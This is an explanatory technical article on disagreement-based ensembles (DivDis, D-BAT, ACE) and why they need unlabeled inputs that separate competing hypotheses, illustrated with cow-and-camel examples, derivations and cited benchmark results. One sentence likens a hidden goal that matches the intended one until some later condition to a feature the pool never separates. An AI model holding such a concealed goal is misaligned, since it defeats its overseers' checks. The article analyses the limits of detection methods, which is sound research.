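# Why disagreement-based ensembles depend on foreseeing deployment inputs

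## What is a disagreement-based ensemble, and what data does it use?

A disagreement-based ensemble is a group of machine-learning models that learn from the same labeled examples but are also trained to give different answers on a separate set of unlabeled inputs. Researchers build such ensembles because labeled data often support more than one explanation, and an explanation that works on the training examples can fail in use. Ordinary training produces one model and therefore only one explanation, whereas a disagreement-based ensemble should contain several, so that someone can pick the right one afterwards.

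A *hypothesis* is a function from inputs to labels or actions that one member of the ensemble might learn. The *source data* are the labeled training examples, which every member must fit. The *unlabeled pool* is a separate set of inputs on which the members learn to disagree. Many papers call it target data or out-of-distribution data. *Deployment inputs* are the inputs the system receives in use, which may differ from both the source data and the unlabeled pool.

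### Cows, camels and underspecified data

The usual example comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), a paper on learning from several environments. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. An image classifier trained on them fails on cows standing on a beach because it has learned a "simple cheat" of labeling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) makes the example stricter by putting every cow in the source data on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that uses the animal and one that uses the background then both score 100%, so the labeled data can't distinguish them. This situation, in which an unintended feature perfectly predicts the label throughout the source data, is called *complete correlation*.

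Data like these are *underspecified*. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, define a whole training pipeline as underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out examples from the training distribution. The standard check on a classifier is to test it on held-out examples, which it has not seen, but the background classifier passes if those examples also show cows on grass.

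D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a more familiar failure, in which the misleading feature really does improve accuracy on the training distribution. One skin-lesion classifier relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Those marks may have reflected information missing from the image, so the most accurate predictor had to use them. The cow and camel example has no such conflict, because the animal classifier is already among the most accurate, but nothing in the data distinguishes it from the other top scorers. The researchers then retrained deep-learning systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. Held-out accuracy stayed the same, but performance on tests designed to stress the systems varied from one run to the next.

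Lee and colleagues write the ambiguity as a set:

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} \mid \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon \}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of functions the model could learn, $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ is the expected error of $f$ on the source distribution $p$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. When the correlation is complete, the background classifier belongs to this set even at $\varepsilon = 0$.

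### Why ordinary training picks the background

Training favors the simpler members of that set. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, a long series of small adjustments that reduce the error, and this procedure tends to find simple functions. This tendency, called *simplicity bias*, often helps, since simple functions are less likely to memorize noise. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed how strong it can be. They joined pairs of small images, a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset and a photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset, so that a zero always came with a car and a one always came with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy from the digit alone. Randomizing the photographs left the networks' outputs essentially unchanged, while randomizing the digits scrambled the outputs. One of the four networks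 reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to tell cars from trucks without any digits, so the photographs were not too hard to learn.

In their synthetic data, Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. Networks used the one simple feature and ignored 249 complex ones, even when the simple feature gave 95% accuracy and each complex feature gave 100%.

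Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an explanation in terms of data compression. They model a learner as picking the predictor $p$ with the lowest total cost

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label that the predictor's errors cost. A complex predictor $c$ then beats a simple predictor $s$ only when

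$$N > \frac{L(c) - L(s)}{D(s) - D(c)}$$

More data therefore helps if the complex feature predicts better. In tests on colored, watermarked digits, the dataset sizes at which networks switched features correlated closely with the predicted sizes (0.976), though the networks switched gradually and the theory predicts a sudden jump. If every cow appears on grass, the animal and the background predict equally well and the formula's denominator is zero, so it predicts no switch to the animal however many more cows on grass are added.

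The bias comes from standard training and is not a hard limit on networks. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that networks do use the photographs in the digit-and-photograph task under a method that works with their highest-ranked spectral components. But an ordinary ensemble of independently trained models is a poor remedy. Shah and colleagues found that such ensembles still ignored every complex feature, and *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a study of simplicity bias in two kinds of network, still lists ensembles among the remedies that have difficulty overcoming it. D'Amour and colleagues saw that different random seeds produce different models, but these models do not differ enough to cover the explanations that matter.

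Lee and colleagues quantified this using Waterbirds, a set of bird images pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They removed every waterbird on land and every landbird on water from the source data, then measured *worst-group accuracy*, a model's lowest accuracy on any combination of bird and background. An ordinary two-member ensemble reached 34.8%. Using extra labels to pick its better member raised that only to 36.0%, while their own two-member method reached 82.4%. However, the comparison is uneven because their method also trained on unlabeled images of the missing combinations.

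### The shared recipe

That method is DivDis, short for Diversify and Disambiguate. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) presents D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), and *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). All three methods have two stages. In the first, the members learn to fit the source data and to disagree on the pool. In the second, somebody chooses a member.

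Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, put the first stage of DivDis and D-BAT into a common form. For $K$ members $h_1, \dots, h_K$, training minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}_S(h_i) \; + \; \frac{\alpha}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} A_U(h_i, h_j)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_S(h_i)$ is the error of member $h_i$ on the source data $S$, $A_U(h_i, h_j)$ measures how far two members agree on the pool $U$, and $\alpha$ sets how much agreement costs. With $\alpha = 0$ the formula describes an ordinary ensemble.

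Suppose the pool contains an unlabeled photograph of a cow on sand, and one member, which uses the background, outputs "camel". A second member can lower its loss by outputting "cow", because training rewards it for disagreeing with the first member on the pool, whether or not its answer is correct. The second member must also classify every source photograph correctly. It can do both by using the animal, but it will learn to do so only if there is no easier solution. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that their method fails when telling pool inputs from source inputs is easier than learning a new feature, since a member can then fit the source data as before and switch its answers on the pool.

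To choose a member, Lee and colleagues either label the pool inputs on which the members differ most (16 by default, one on the simplest tasks) or have a person inspect which part of an image each member relies on. Pagliardini and colleagues either select a member using labeled validation data or average the members. Daniels and colleagues propose choosing one using a small number of labels from the target setting.

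### Three ways to score disagreement

DivDis trains its members together, as separate output layers ("heads") on one shared network. Its loss is

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_S(h_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{y}_j) \,\|\, p(\hat{y}_i) \otimes p(\hat{y}_j)\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i) \,\|\, p(y)\big)$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction of head $i$ on a pool input. The joint distribution $p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{y}_j)$ gives how often each pair of answers occurs across the pool, such as "cow" from one head and "camel" from the other. The product $p(\hat{y}_i) \otimes p(\hat{y}_j)$ gives how often those pairs would occur if the two heads answered independently. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ more. The middle term is therefore the *mutual information* between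 the heads, which is how much knowing one head's answer reduces uncertainty about the other's. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two pool terms.

If a pool has equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand, an animal head and a background head produce each of the four answer pairs a quarter of the time, so their mutual information is zero. Two identical heads that split the pool evenly have a mutual information of one bit, the maximum for two classes. A head that outputs "cow" for every pool input also has zero mutual information with any other head, so it would satisfy the middle term in the loss without having learned anything useful. The last term discourages this by pulling each head's overall mix of answers towards an expected mix $p(y)$, often the proportions in the source data.

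D-BAT scores one pool input at a time. For two classes, 0 and 1, the agreement of models $h_1$ and $h_2$ on a pool input $\tilde{x}$ is

$$A_{\tilde{x}}(h_1, h_2) = -\log\left( p^{(0)}_{h_1,\tilde{x}} \, p^{(1)}_{h_2,\tilde{x}} + p^{(1)}_{h_1,\tilde{x}} \, p^{(0)}_{h_2,\tilde{x}} \right)$$

where $p^{(y)}_{h,\tilde{x}}$ is the probability that model $h$ gives to class $y$. The sum in parentheses is the probability that the two models differ if each draws its answer at random from its own probabilities. If both give "camel" a probability of 0.9, that sum is 0.18 and the penalty is about 1.7 (with natural logarithms). If the second model gives "cow" 0.9 instead, the sum is 0.82 and the penalty falls to about 0.2. The full loss for $h_2$ adds these penalties over the pool, with weight $\alpha$, to its error on the source data.

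D-BAT trains its members one after another, as separate networks. The first is trained normally, so it usually learns the simplest feature, and the second is then trained to disagree with it. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both at once, but found that this was unstable and could miss the simplest solution, which might be the right one. However, Daniels and colleagues report that D-BAT does poorly on datasets where neither feature is much simpler than the other, because the first model then learns a blend of the two, leaving no single feature for the second to disagree with.

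DivDis and D-BAT define diversity differently. Lee and colleagues (DivDis) argue that a model and its exact opposite disagree everywhere while using the same features, so a diversity measure should count them as dependent, as mutual information does. Pagliardini and colleagues (D-BAT) consider mutual information the wrong measure for that same reason, because they regard two models that contradict each other on the whole pool as maximally diverse. Both arguments have merit. In a pool of only cows on sand and camels on grass, the animal classifier and the background classifier are exact opposites, so which loss is better depends on how often the two hypotheses differ in the pool.

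ACE demands disagreement on only part of the pool. For two heads with parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and leaving out optional weights, its pool loss is

$$\frac{1}{k_{01}} \sum_{i \in \mathrm{Top}(0,1)} \big[\ell(0 \mid x_i, \theta_1) + \ell(1 \mid x_i, \theta_2)\big] + \frac{1}{k_{10}} \sum_{j \in \mathrm{Top}(1,0)} \big[\ell(1 \mid x_j, \theta_1) + \ell(0 \mid x_j, \theta_2)\big]$$

Here $\ell(y \mid x, \theta)$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that a head gives to label $y$ on input $x$. The set $\mathrm{Top}(0,1)$ contains the $k_{01}$ pool inputs on which the heads are currently most likely to answer 0 and 1 respectively, and $\mathrm{Top}(1,0)$ is defined the same way with the answers swapped. The loss includes only these inputs and makes the heads more confident in their disagreements on them, so small accidental differences between the heads grow into distinct hypotheses.

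ACE users set $k$ by choosing a lower bound on the *disagreement rate*, the share of pool inputs on which the two hypotheses differ. With 1,000 pool inputs and a bound of 0.1 split evenly between the two sets, each set holds 50 inputs. Training recomputes the sets at every batch and gradually raises the bound from zero. The heads train together on a shared network. Daniels and colleagues say this training stays stable because each head learns from fixed target labels rather than from the other head's shifting probabilities.

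| Method | Source data | Unlabeled pool | Labels for choosing a member | Training order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis | Labeled examples for every head | Inputs, plus an expected mix of labels | 16 by default, 1 on simple tasks, none with human inspection | Together |
| D-BAT | Labeled examples for every model | Inputs only | A labeled validation set, or none if the members are averaged | In turn |
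| ACE | Labeled examples for every head | Inputs, plus a lower bound on the disagreement rate | A small number | Together |

The pool is the hardest item in this table to obtain. Any supervised task already comes with source labels, and choosing a member takes only a few more labels. As Benoit and colleagues note, those labels can't identify a correct member if none has learned the desired hypothesis. Only the pool makes the members disagree, and in the benchmark experiments the researchers knew that it contained the examples needed. Lee and colleagues used the original Waterbirds validation set as their pool, which includes the waterbirds on land and landbirds on water that they had cut from the source data. They say they rely on a pool in which the misleading attribute no longer tracks the label perfectly. For cows and camels, that means having photographs of cows on sand or camels on grass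 before training starts, though the photographs can be unlabeled.

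## Why can two hypotheses be separated only by inputs on which they differ?

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE need photographs such as cows on sand because their disagreement terms depend only on the ensemble members' outputs on pool inputs. If two hypotheses give the same outputs on every pool input, swapping one for the other doesn't change the disagreement term, so the term can't favor either.

### Hypotheses that count as one

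Lee and colleagues make this idea precise, starting from the set $\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon}$ of functions with a source error of at most $\varepsilon$, which they call the *$\varepsilon$-optimal set*. If error means the share of wrong labels, two functions in this set can differ on at most $2\varepsilon$ of source inputs, because at least one of them is wrong wherever they differ. More source examples therefore give almost no reason to prefer one over the other. Lee and colleagues argue that a learner in this position should spread its belief over the whole set, but the set is far too large to search. They therefore compare functions only on a pool $\mathcal{D} = \{x_1, \dots, x_n\}$:

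$$f \underset{\mathcal{D}}{\sim} g \quad \text{if} \quad f(x) = g(x) \ \text{ for all } x \in \mathcal{D}$$

Functions that give the same label to every pool input form an *equivalence class* and count as one function. With $n$ pool inputs and $q$ possible labels, there are at most $q^n$ classes, so we can compare finite lists of predictions instead of searching through infinitely many functions.

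According to Lee and colleagues, choosing a pool also means stating which kinds of variation between functions matter most. The pool determines which differences between hypotheses training can act on. A pool with cows on sand separates the animal classifier from the background classifier. A pool of unusual cow breeds, all standing on grass, might separate a classifier that uses coat pattern from one that uses body shape, but it would not separate the animal and background classifiers.

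In one experiment by Lee and colleagues, the inputs are points on a plane. The source data occupy only the upper-left quadrant (label 0) and the lower-right quadrant (label 1), while the pool covers all four. They used DivDis to train 20 linear heads, whose boundaries together spanned the range of straight lines that fit the source labels. All of those lines give the same labels in the upper-left and lower-right quadrants. If the pool had covered only those two quadrants, the 20 heads would have belonged to a single class of hypotheses.

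### Two features and four inputs

In the smallest case of this kind, each input has two binary features, $C$ and $S$ (color and shape in one experiment by Pagliardini and colleagues), and both equal the label throughout the source data. For cows and camels, $C$ would be the background (0 for grass, 1 for sand) and $S$ the animal (0 for cow, 1 for camel). Pagliardini and colleagues prove that if the first model uses only $C$, D-BAT's second model will use only $S$.

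Sixteen functions assign a 0 or a 1 to the four possible inputs, and the source labels rule out all but four of them:

| Input $(C, S)$ | Photograph | Where it appears | $C$ | $S$ | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | Cow on grass | Source | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1) | Camel on sand | Source | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,1) | Camel on grass | Pool | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,0) | Cow on sand | Pool | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

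"Both" outputs "camel" only if the photograph shows a camel and sand, and "Either" outputs "camel" if it shows at least one of them.

Let $p(c,s)$ be the probability that the second model gives to "camel". The first model outputs "camel" for a cow on sand and "cow" for a camel on grass, so D-BAT's average agreement penalty over the pool is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[-\log(1 - p(1,0)) - \log p(0,1)\big]$$

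This reaches its minimum of zero only when $p(1,0) = 0$ and $p(0,1) = 1$. The source labels already require $p(0,0) = 0$ and $p(1,1) = 1$. These four values are the $S$ column of the table.

The proof needs both of the mixed photographs. If the pool contained only cows on sand, the penalty would set $p(1,0)$ to 0 but leave $p(0,1)$ unconstrained, so "Both" would do as well as $S$. If it contained only camels on grass, "Either" would do as well as $S$. With neither, all four hypotheses would fall into one class. Pagliardini and colleagues also state that the pool must contain the features in different combinations, which they call counterfactual correlations. The theorem assumes that the pool contains only such inputs. When they are rare, the outcome also depends on which loss the researchers use.

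The theorem's wording is looser than its proof. It describes the pool as uniform over all six combinations of $C$, $S$ and label that are missing from the source data. These include a cow on grass labeled "camel" and a camel on sand labeled "cow". Since the pool has no labels, those two would look like ordinary source photographs and make up a third of it. On them, the second model would have to agree with the first to fit the source labels and disagree with it to keep the penalty finite, which is impossible. The proof avoids this conflict by including only the two mixed photographs, each with weight one half.

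### A pool that repeats the source data

Now suppose the pool contains only cows on grass and camels on sand, in the same proportions as the source data. Take one such photograph, and let the first model give its correct label a probability of 1. If the second model gives that label probability $p$, its source loss is $-\log p$ and its agreement penalty is $-\log(1-p)$. With weight $\alpha$ on the penalty, training minimizes

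$$-\log p - \alpha \log(1 - p)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$-\frac{1}{p} + \frac{\alpha}{1-p} = 0 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p = \frac{1}{1+\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the second model gives the correct label a probability of 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it gives about 0.91. Pagliardini and colleagues used values from 1 down to $10^{-6}$, depending on the experiment, and the effect would be negligible at the smallest values. At any $\alpha$, the disagreement term now lowers the second model's confidence on photographs that it could classify perfectly, and by the same amount whether the model uses $C$ or $S$. The probabilities $p(0,1)$ and $p(1,0)$, which distinguish the two hypotheses, no longer appear in the loss.

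The size of this cost depends on the assumption that the first model is certain, but the loss has no term for cows on sand whether or not that assumption holds. If the first model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the best $p$ is about 0.56 for $\alpha = 1$, and for $\alpha = 0.1$ the second model can be fully confident.

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, derive a more general formula. They study objectives that reward a model for matching reference labels on one distribution and contradicting a reference model on another, and they treat D-BAT as an example. Where the source label and the first model's answer are the same, the best probability for that label is

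$$\left(1 + \alpha \, \frac{p_{\text{pool}}(x)}{p_{\text{source}}(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

where $p_{\text{pool}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{source}}(x)$ are the densities of input $x$ in the two datasets. Equal densities give $1/(1+\alpha)$ again. If $\alpha = 1$ and a kind of photograph is twice as common in the pool as in the source data, the result is one third, so a two-class model gives the wrong answer. Marchant and colleagues find the same switch in the underlying objective, which simply counts agreements and disagreements, so the logarithms are not to blame for it. Their formula also shows what would happen under the looser wording of the D-BAT theorem if training only penalized source errors instead of forbidding them. With $\alpha = 1$, the second model would still use $S$ on the mixed photographs, but its confidence on source photographs would fall to 0.75.

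DivDis has a similar conflict. Two heads that fit the source labels agree on every input in a repeated pool, so their mutual information is at its maximum and can fall only if one of them becomes less reliable on source inputs. For ACE, Daniels and colleagues prove that correct hypotheses achieve the lowest possible loss if the lower bound on the disagreement rate is no higher than the true rate. The true rate in a repeated pool is zero, so the bound must also be zero to meet this condition, and the loss then includes no pool inputs.

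The argument that motivates D-BAT leads to the same conclusion. Pagliardini and colleagues assume that some hypothesis is correct on both the source data and the pool. The first model's error on the pool then can't exceed its largest possible disagreement there with a hypothesis that fits the source data. If the pool only repeats the source data, this limit is zero. The first model does make no mistakes on cows on grass, but the limit doesn't apply to its errors on cows on sand.

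Benoit and colleagues therefore expect both D-BAT and DivDis to fall to chance accuracy on the digit-and-photograph task as the two features become completely correlated in the pool. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) explain that disagreement is hard to obtain with only a training set, because the models must fit all the available examples and therefore agree on them. They add that for ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labeled training photographs, it is unclear even how to define a set of images whose features relate to their labels in a clearly different way.

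### A third feature that the pool never separates

A pool can separate some hypotheses but not others. For example, a third feature, $T$, might equal $C$ in every source and pool input. $T$ could be whether the photograph has a date stamp, if the camera used for every desert photograph prints one and the camera used for every pasture photograph doesn't. If we write each input as $(C, S, T)$, the source data contain (0,0,0) and (1,1,1), and the pool contains (0,1,0) and (1,0,1). Neither contains any of the other four possible inputs, in which $C$ and $T$ differ.

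There are 256 functions from three binary features to a binary label. Of these, 64 fit the source labels, and they fall into four classes of 16 according to their answers on the pool. $S$ is in one class, while $C$ and $T$ share another. If the first model uses $C$, D-BAT trains the second model to give the same answers as $S$ on the pool. If the first model uses $T$, the calculation is the same. The method can therefore separate $S$ from $C$ but not $C$ from $T$.

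Adding members doesn't help. $C$ and $S$ give opposite answers on every pool input, so a third member can't contradict both. If the first two members are certain, the third member's penalty on each pool input is proportional to

$$-\log p - \log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.5$. Training therefore pushes the third member towards indecision, and gives it no reason to learn $T$. A larger pool doesn't help either if $C$ and $T$ match in every new input. Even labeling the whole pool wouldn't reveal which of the two is right, because they predict the same label for each photograph.

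Daniels and colleagues assume in their problem statement that every pair of hypotheses differs somewhere in the target distribution, which excludes this case. However, their overall measure of disagreement would not reveal a violation of this assumption. When there are more than two hypotheses, it counts every input on which at least two of them differ. Here that is 100% of the pool, although $C$ and $T$ agree on all of it.

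The date stamp does no harm if the animal is the intended feature, since $S$ has a class of its own. But if the task is to recognize deserts, a classifier that uses $T$ works only until it receives a desert photograph without a stamp. A hidden goal that matches the intended one until some later condition arises would be in the same position as $T$.

### What other biases can still decide

These results limit only what the disagreement term can do. A network still produces an output for a desert photograph without a date stamp, even if no loss term involved such a photograph. Its architecture, its pretraining and the optimizer determine that output, and they may favor the intended hypothesis. If deserts are easier to recognize than date stamps, simplicity bias will probably produce the desert classifier even without an ensemble.

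Such biases matter even when the pool contains every separating input. In the two-feature table, suppose that $S$ is correct and an ensemble consists of $C$, "Both" and "Either". Each pair of members agrees on at most half of the pool, so the ensemble is diverse, yet no member labels more than half of the pool correctly. Benoit and colleagues prove that this can happen at any scale. For $n$ unlabeled inputs, there can be $2n - 1$ hypotheses that fit the source data and differ pairwise on at least half of those inputs, though none labels more than half of them correctly. An ensemble therefore needs something besides disagreement to lead its members to accurate hypotheses.

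In another experiment, Benoit and colleagues showed that the architecture strongly affects the result. They split the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups to create a true labeling, then chose two alternative labelings, one that a plain fully connected network tends to learn and one that ResNet18, a convolutional image network, tends to learn. The source data contained only images on which all three labelings matched. In one pool, the fully connected network's labeling was always wrong and ResNet18's was right half the time. D-BAT reached 89.2% accuracy with the fully connected network and 56.7% with ResNet18. In a pool with the roles reversed, it reached 55.4% with the fully connected network and 77.0% with ResNet18. The pool could provide inputs for contradicting a wrong hypothesis, but the architecture influenced which hypothesis the first model learned and therefore which one the second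 model had to contradict.

The choice among hypotheses within a class also depends on biases. Suppose every pool photograph is slightly blurred and every source photograph is sharp. One hypothesis classifies sharp photographs by background and reverses that rule on blurred ones. It outputs "cow" for a blurred cow on sand and "camel" for a blurred camel on grass, so it matches the animal classifier on every source and pool photograph. But it outputs "camel" for a sharp photograph of a cow on sand. Pagliardini and colleagues warn of this shortcut when the pool is easy to tell from the source data. They report that larger networks learn such shortcuts more easily, which is one reason they gave those networks a smaller $\alpha$. Daniels and colleagues list the same problem as one of ACE's two fundamental limitations and suggest penalizing differences between a network's representations of source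 and pool inputs.

*Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021) provides evidence from methods that don't reward disagreement. In *self-training*, a model learns from its own predictions on unlabeled data, and in *co-training*, two models learn from each other's. The experiments used unlabeled images that lacked a misleading correlation found in the labeled data, because otherwise no image could contradict it. Self-training on these images still did not significantly improve a standard model or one biased towards texture. Co-training did better when it paired the texture-biased model with one biased towards shape, whose predictions on the unlabeled images did not follow the misleading correlation.

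## How often must the hypotheses differ in the unlabeled pool?

D-BAT, DivDis and ACE all need the hypotheses to differ on some pool inputs, but how many varies by method. D-BAT works best when two hypotheses differ on every pool input, and DivDis works best when they differ on about half. ACE only needs them to differ on a minimum share of the pool, which its user has to guess.

The papers measure this share in different ways. Benoit and colleagues use the *spurious ratio*, the share of inputs on which an unintended hypothesis gives the correct label, so the disagreement rate is one minus their figure. Daniels and colleagues use the *mix rate*, which equals the disagreement rate when there are only two hypotheses. For the animal and background classifiers, the figures convert as follows:

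| Pool | Disagreement rate | Spurious ratio | Mix rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only cows on grass and camels on sand | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All four combinations equally often | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only cows on sand and camels on grass | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Lee and colleagues also vary a "mix ratio", but theirs describes how far the source data, not the unlabeled pool, depart from complete correlation.

### Each loss has its own best rate

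Benoit and colleagues prove that D-BAT and DivDis need the hypotheses to differ at different rates in the unlabeled pool, using a task much like Lee and colleagues' four-quadrant one. Inputs are points $(x_1, x_2)$ with both coordinates between −1 and 1. The true rule gives label 1 when $x_1 > 0$, and an unintended rule gives label 1 when $x_2 < 0$. The source data fill the upper-left and lower-right quadrants, where the two rules match. The rules always differ in the other two quadrants. The possible hypotheses are straight boundaries through the center, and the first model has already learned the unintended rule.

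The second model then depends on the pool. The percentages below give its accuracy over the whole square:

| Disagreement rate | Second model under D-BAT | Second model under DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | True rule (100%) | Diagonal boundary, label 1 when $x_1 > x_2$ (75%) |
| 0.5 | Opposite of the unintended rule, label 1 when $x_2 > 0$ (50%) | True rule (100%) |

At a rate of 1, the pool covers only the two quadrants where the rules differ. D-BAT rewards the second model for contradicting the first on every pool input. Both the true rule and the exact opposite of the unintended rule do this, but only the true rule also fits the source labels. DivDis rewards independence, which here means agreeing with the first model on half of the pool. The true rule disagrees with the first model on the whole pool, so each model's answer determines the other's, and their mutual information is as high as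 if they were identical. DivDis therefore favors the diagonal boundary, which fits the source labels and makes the two models independent by cutting both quadrants in half.

At a rate of 0.5, the pool covers the whole square, and the true rule agrees with the unintended rule on exactly half of it, as DivDis requires. D-BAT still rewards contradiction everywhere, including in the quadrants where the source labels already determine the answer, but the only boundary that contradicts the first model everywhere gets every source label wrong.

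For a disagreement rate $d$ between 0.5 and 1, the DivDis boundary makes an angle of

$$\beta = \frac{\pi}{2} - \arctan\left(2 - \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

with the horizontal axis. At $d = 0.75$ this is about 56 degrees, and the second model is right on 83% of the square. DivDis therefore gets gradually worse as the rate moves away from 0.5. The proof covers a version of DivDis that trains its members in turn. For the usual joint training Benoit and colleagues give only experiments, in which DivDis recovered both rules at 0.5 and missed the true rule at 1.

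The D-BAT half of the proof is weaker. It assumes that models output only probabilities of 0 or 1, so a single pool point in a source quadrant makes the penalty infinite unless the second model contradicts the first one there. In theory, any rate below 1 then turns the boundary all the way round. But under the same assumption, a wrong answer on a source point also makes the usual source loss infinite, so the proof doesn't settle which term wins. With ordinary probabilities, the weight $\alpha$ on the penalty decides. If the first model is certain, and the pool points in the source quadrants are spread like the source data, minimizing the source loss plus the weighted penalty gives the correct source label a probability of

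$$\frac{1}{1 + \alpha(1 - d)}$$

At a rate of 0.5, the loss still favors the correct label as long as $\alpha$ is below 2. A sufficiently flexible model could then fit the source labels and disagree with the first model where the rules differ, as the true rule does. In the experiments, D-BAT's boundary turned gradually as the rate fell. A small neural network showed the same pattern and misclassified some source data at rates of 0.75 and 0.5.

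### Testing the rates on images

Benoit and colleagues next tested both losses on the digit-and-photograph task. In a chosen share of each pool's images, they paired digits and photographs as in the source data (zeros with cars, ones with trucks), and in the rest they reversed the pairing. In the test images, digits and photographs were uncorrelated, and the photograph determined the correct label. They scored the best member of each ensemble, so a poor result means that no member had learned to use the photographs well.

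D-BAT again did best at a rate of 1 and DivDis at 0.5. Accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower at other rates. As the rate fell from 0.5 towards zero, the accuracy of all the methods fell towards the 50% expected from random guessing. Replacing the cars and trucks with coats and dresses gave a similar pattern.

These runs used large weights on the disagreement terms, 5 for D-BAT and 50 for DivDis. D-BAT's weight is well over the limit of 2 calculated above, so the weight alone could have caused its trouble at a rate of 0.5. To check this, Benoit and colleagues chose the best weight separately for each pool using labeled validation images without the correlation, which someone with only an unlabeled pool couldn't do. Even with these weights, D-BAT remained best at a rate of 1 and DivDis at 0.5. Larger weights generally gave higher accuracy. A small weight avoids the conflict with the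 source labels, but it is probably too weak to move a network away from the digits.

Adding members didn't help either. In a related test on the fully correlated version of Waterbirds, D-BAT's best member had a worst-group accuracy of 57.1% with two, three, four or five members in the ensemble. DivDis stayed between 48.4% and 51.7%, and did worse with much larger ensembles, such as 64 heads. The D-BAT result fits the argument that a third member has little to learn once the first two disagree on every input in the pool.

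The effect was much smaller on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The task was to recognize hair color when gender predicted it perfectly in the source data. Average test accuracy was:

| Disagreement rate | D-BAT | DivDis, trained in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Moving from a method's better rate to its worse nonzero rate lowered average accuracy by less than 2 points, while a pool with no disagreement lowered it by 8 to 13 points. At a rate of 1, supposedly ideal for D-BAT, the two methods tied. On these photographs, having separating inputs in the pool mattered far more than having a share of them that suited the loss. However, average accuracy can hide failures on rare groups such as blond men, and with no rates tested between 0 and 0.5, it is unclear how few separating inputs would have been enough.

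### The rate depends on what the first model learns

A disagreement rate depends on both the pool and the pair of hypotheses being compared. Someone collecting a pool can't calculate the rate without knowing which unintended hypothesis the first model will learn, and that varies with the architecture.

This explains the reversal in Benoit and colleagues' experiment with a fully connected network and ResNet18. In each of the two pools, D-BAT did well with the network whose preferred labeling differed from the true one on every input, and poorly with the one whose preferred labeling differed on half.

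D-BAT's second model learns to disagree with the first on the whole pool. If it succeeds, it is right exactly where the first model is wrong, so its accuracy on similar inputs equals the rate at which the first model disagrees with the true labeling. A rate of 1 would give 100% accuracy, and a rate of 0.5 would give 50%. The two low results, 56.7% and 55.4%, are close to 50%. The two high ones, 89.2% and 77.0%, fall short of 100%, as expected from networks that learn neither the labels nor the disagreement perfectly. When Benoit and colleagues changed the pool in small steps from one extreme to the other, accuracy changed linearly, which also fits this calculation. They found a similar reversal with a vision transformer and ResNet18. They expect DivDis to depend on the architecture in the same way but did not test this, because DivDis trains its models jointly, which makes such an experiment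 hard to design.

A team could therefore collect an unlabeled pool that suits D-BAT with one network, switch to a network that scores better on standard benchmarks, and end up with near-chance accuracy even though the data hasn't changed.

### Assuming only a minimum rate

Benoit and colleagues suggest either collecting a pool with a particular rate or combining the two losses in proportions based on an estimate of the rate. Daniels and colleagues instead designed ACE to need only a lower bound on the rate.

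Their argument uses the idea of a *proper* scoring rule, one that gives the truth the best possible score. In this setting the truth is a pair of heads that match the two hypotheses exactly, and a loss is proper if no other pair can achieve a lower value. They prove that D-BAT's loss is proper only at a disagreement rate of 1. DivDis's loss is proper only at the rate

$$r^* = q_1(0)\,q_2(1) + q_1(1)\,q_2(0)$$

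where $q_i(y)$ is the share of pool inputs to which hypothesis $i$ gives label $y$. This is how often two independent hypotheses would differ. If half of the pool photographs show cows and half show grass, $r^*$ is 0.5. If 80% show cows and 80% show grass, it is only 0.32. In the CelebA pools that Daniels and colleagues built, the actual rate matched $r^*$ at about 0.75. The figure of 0.5 for DivDis therefore holds only when the classes are balanced.

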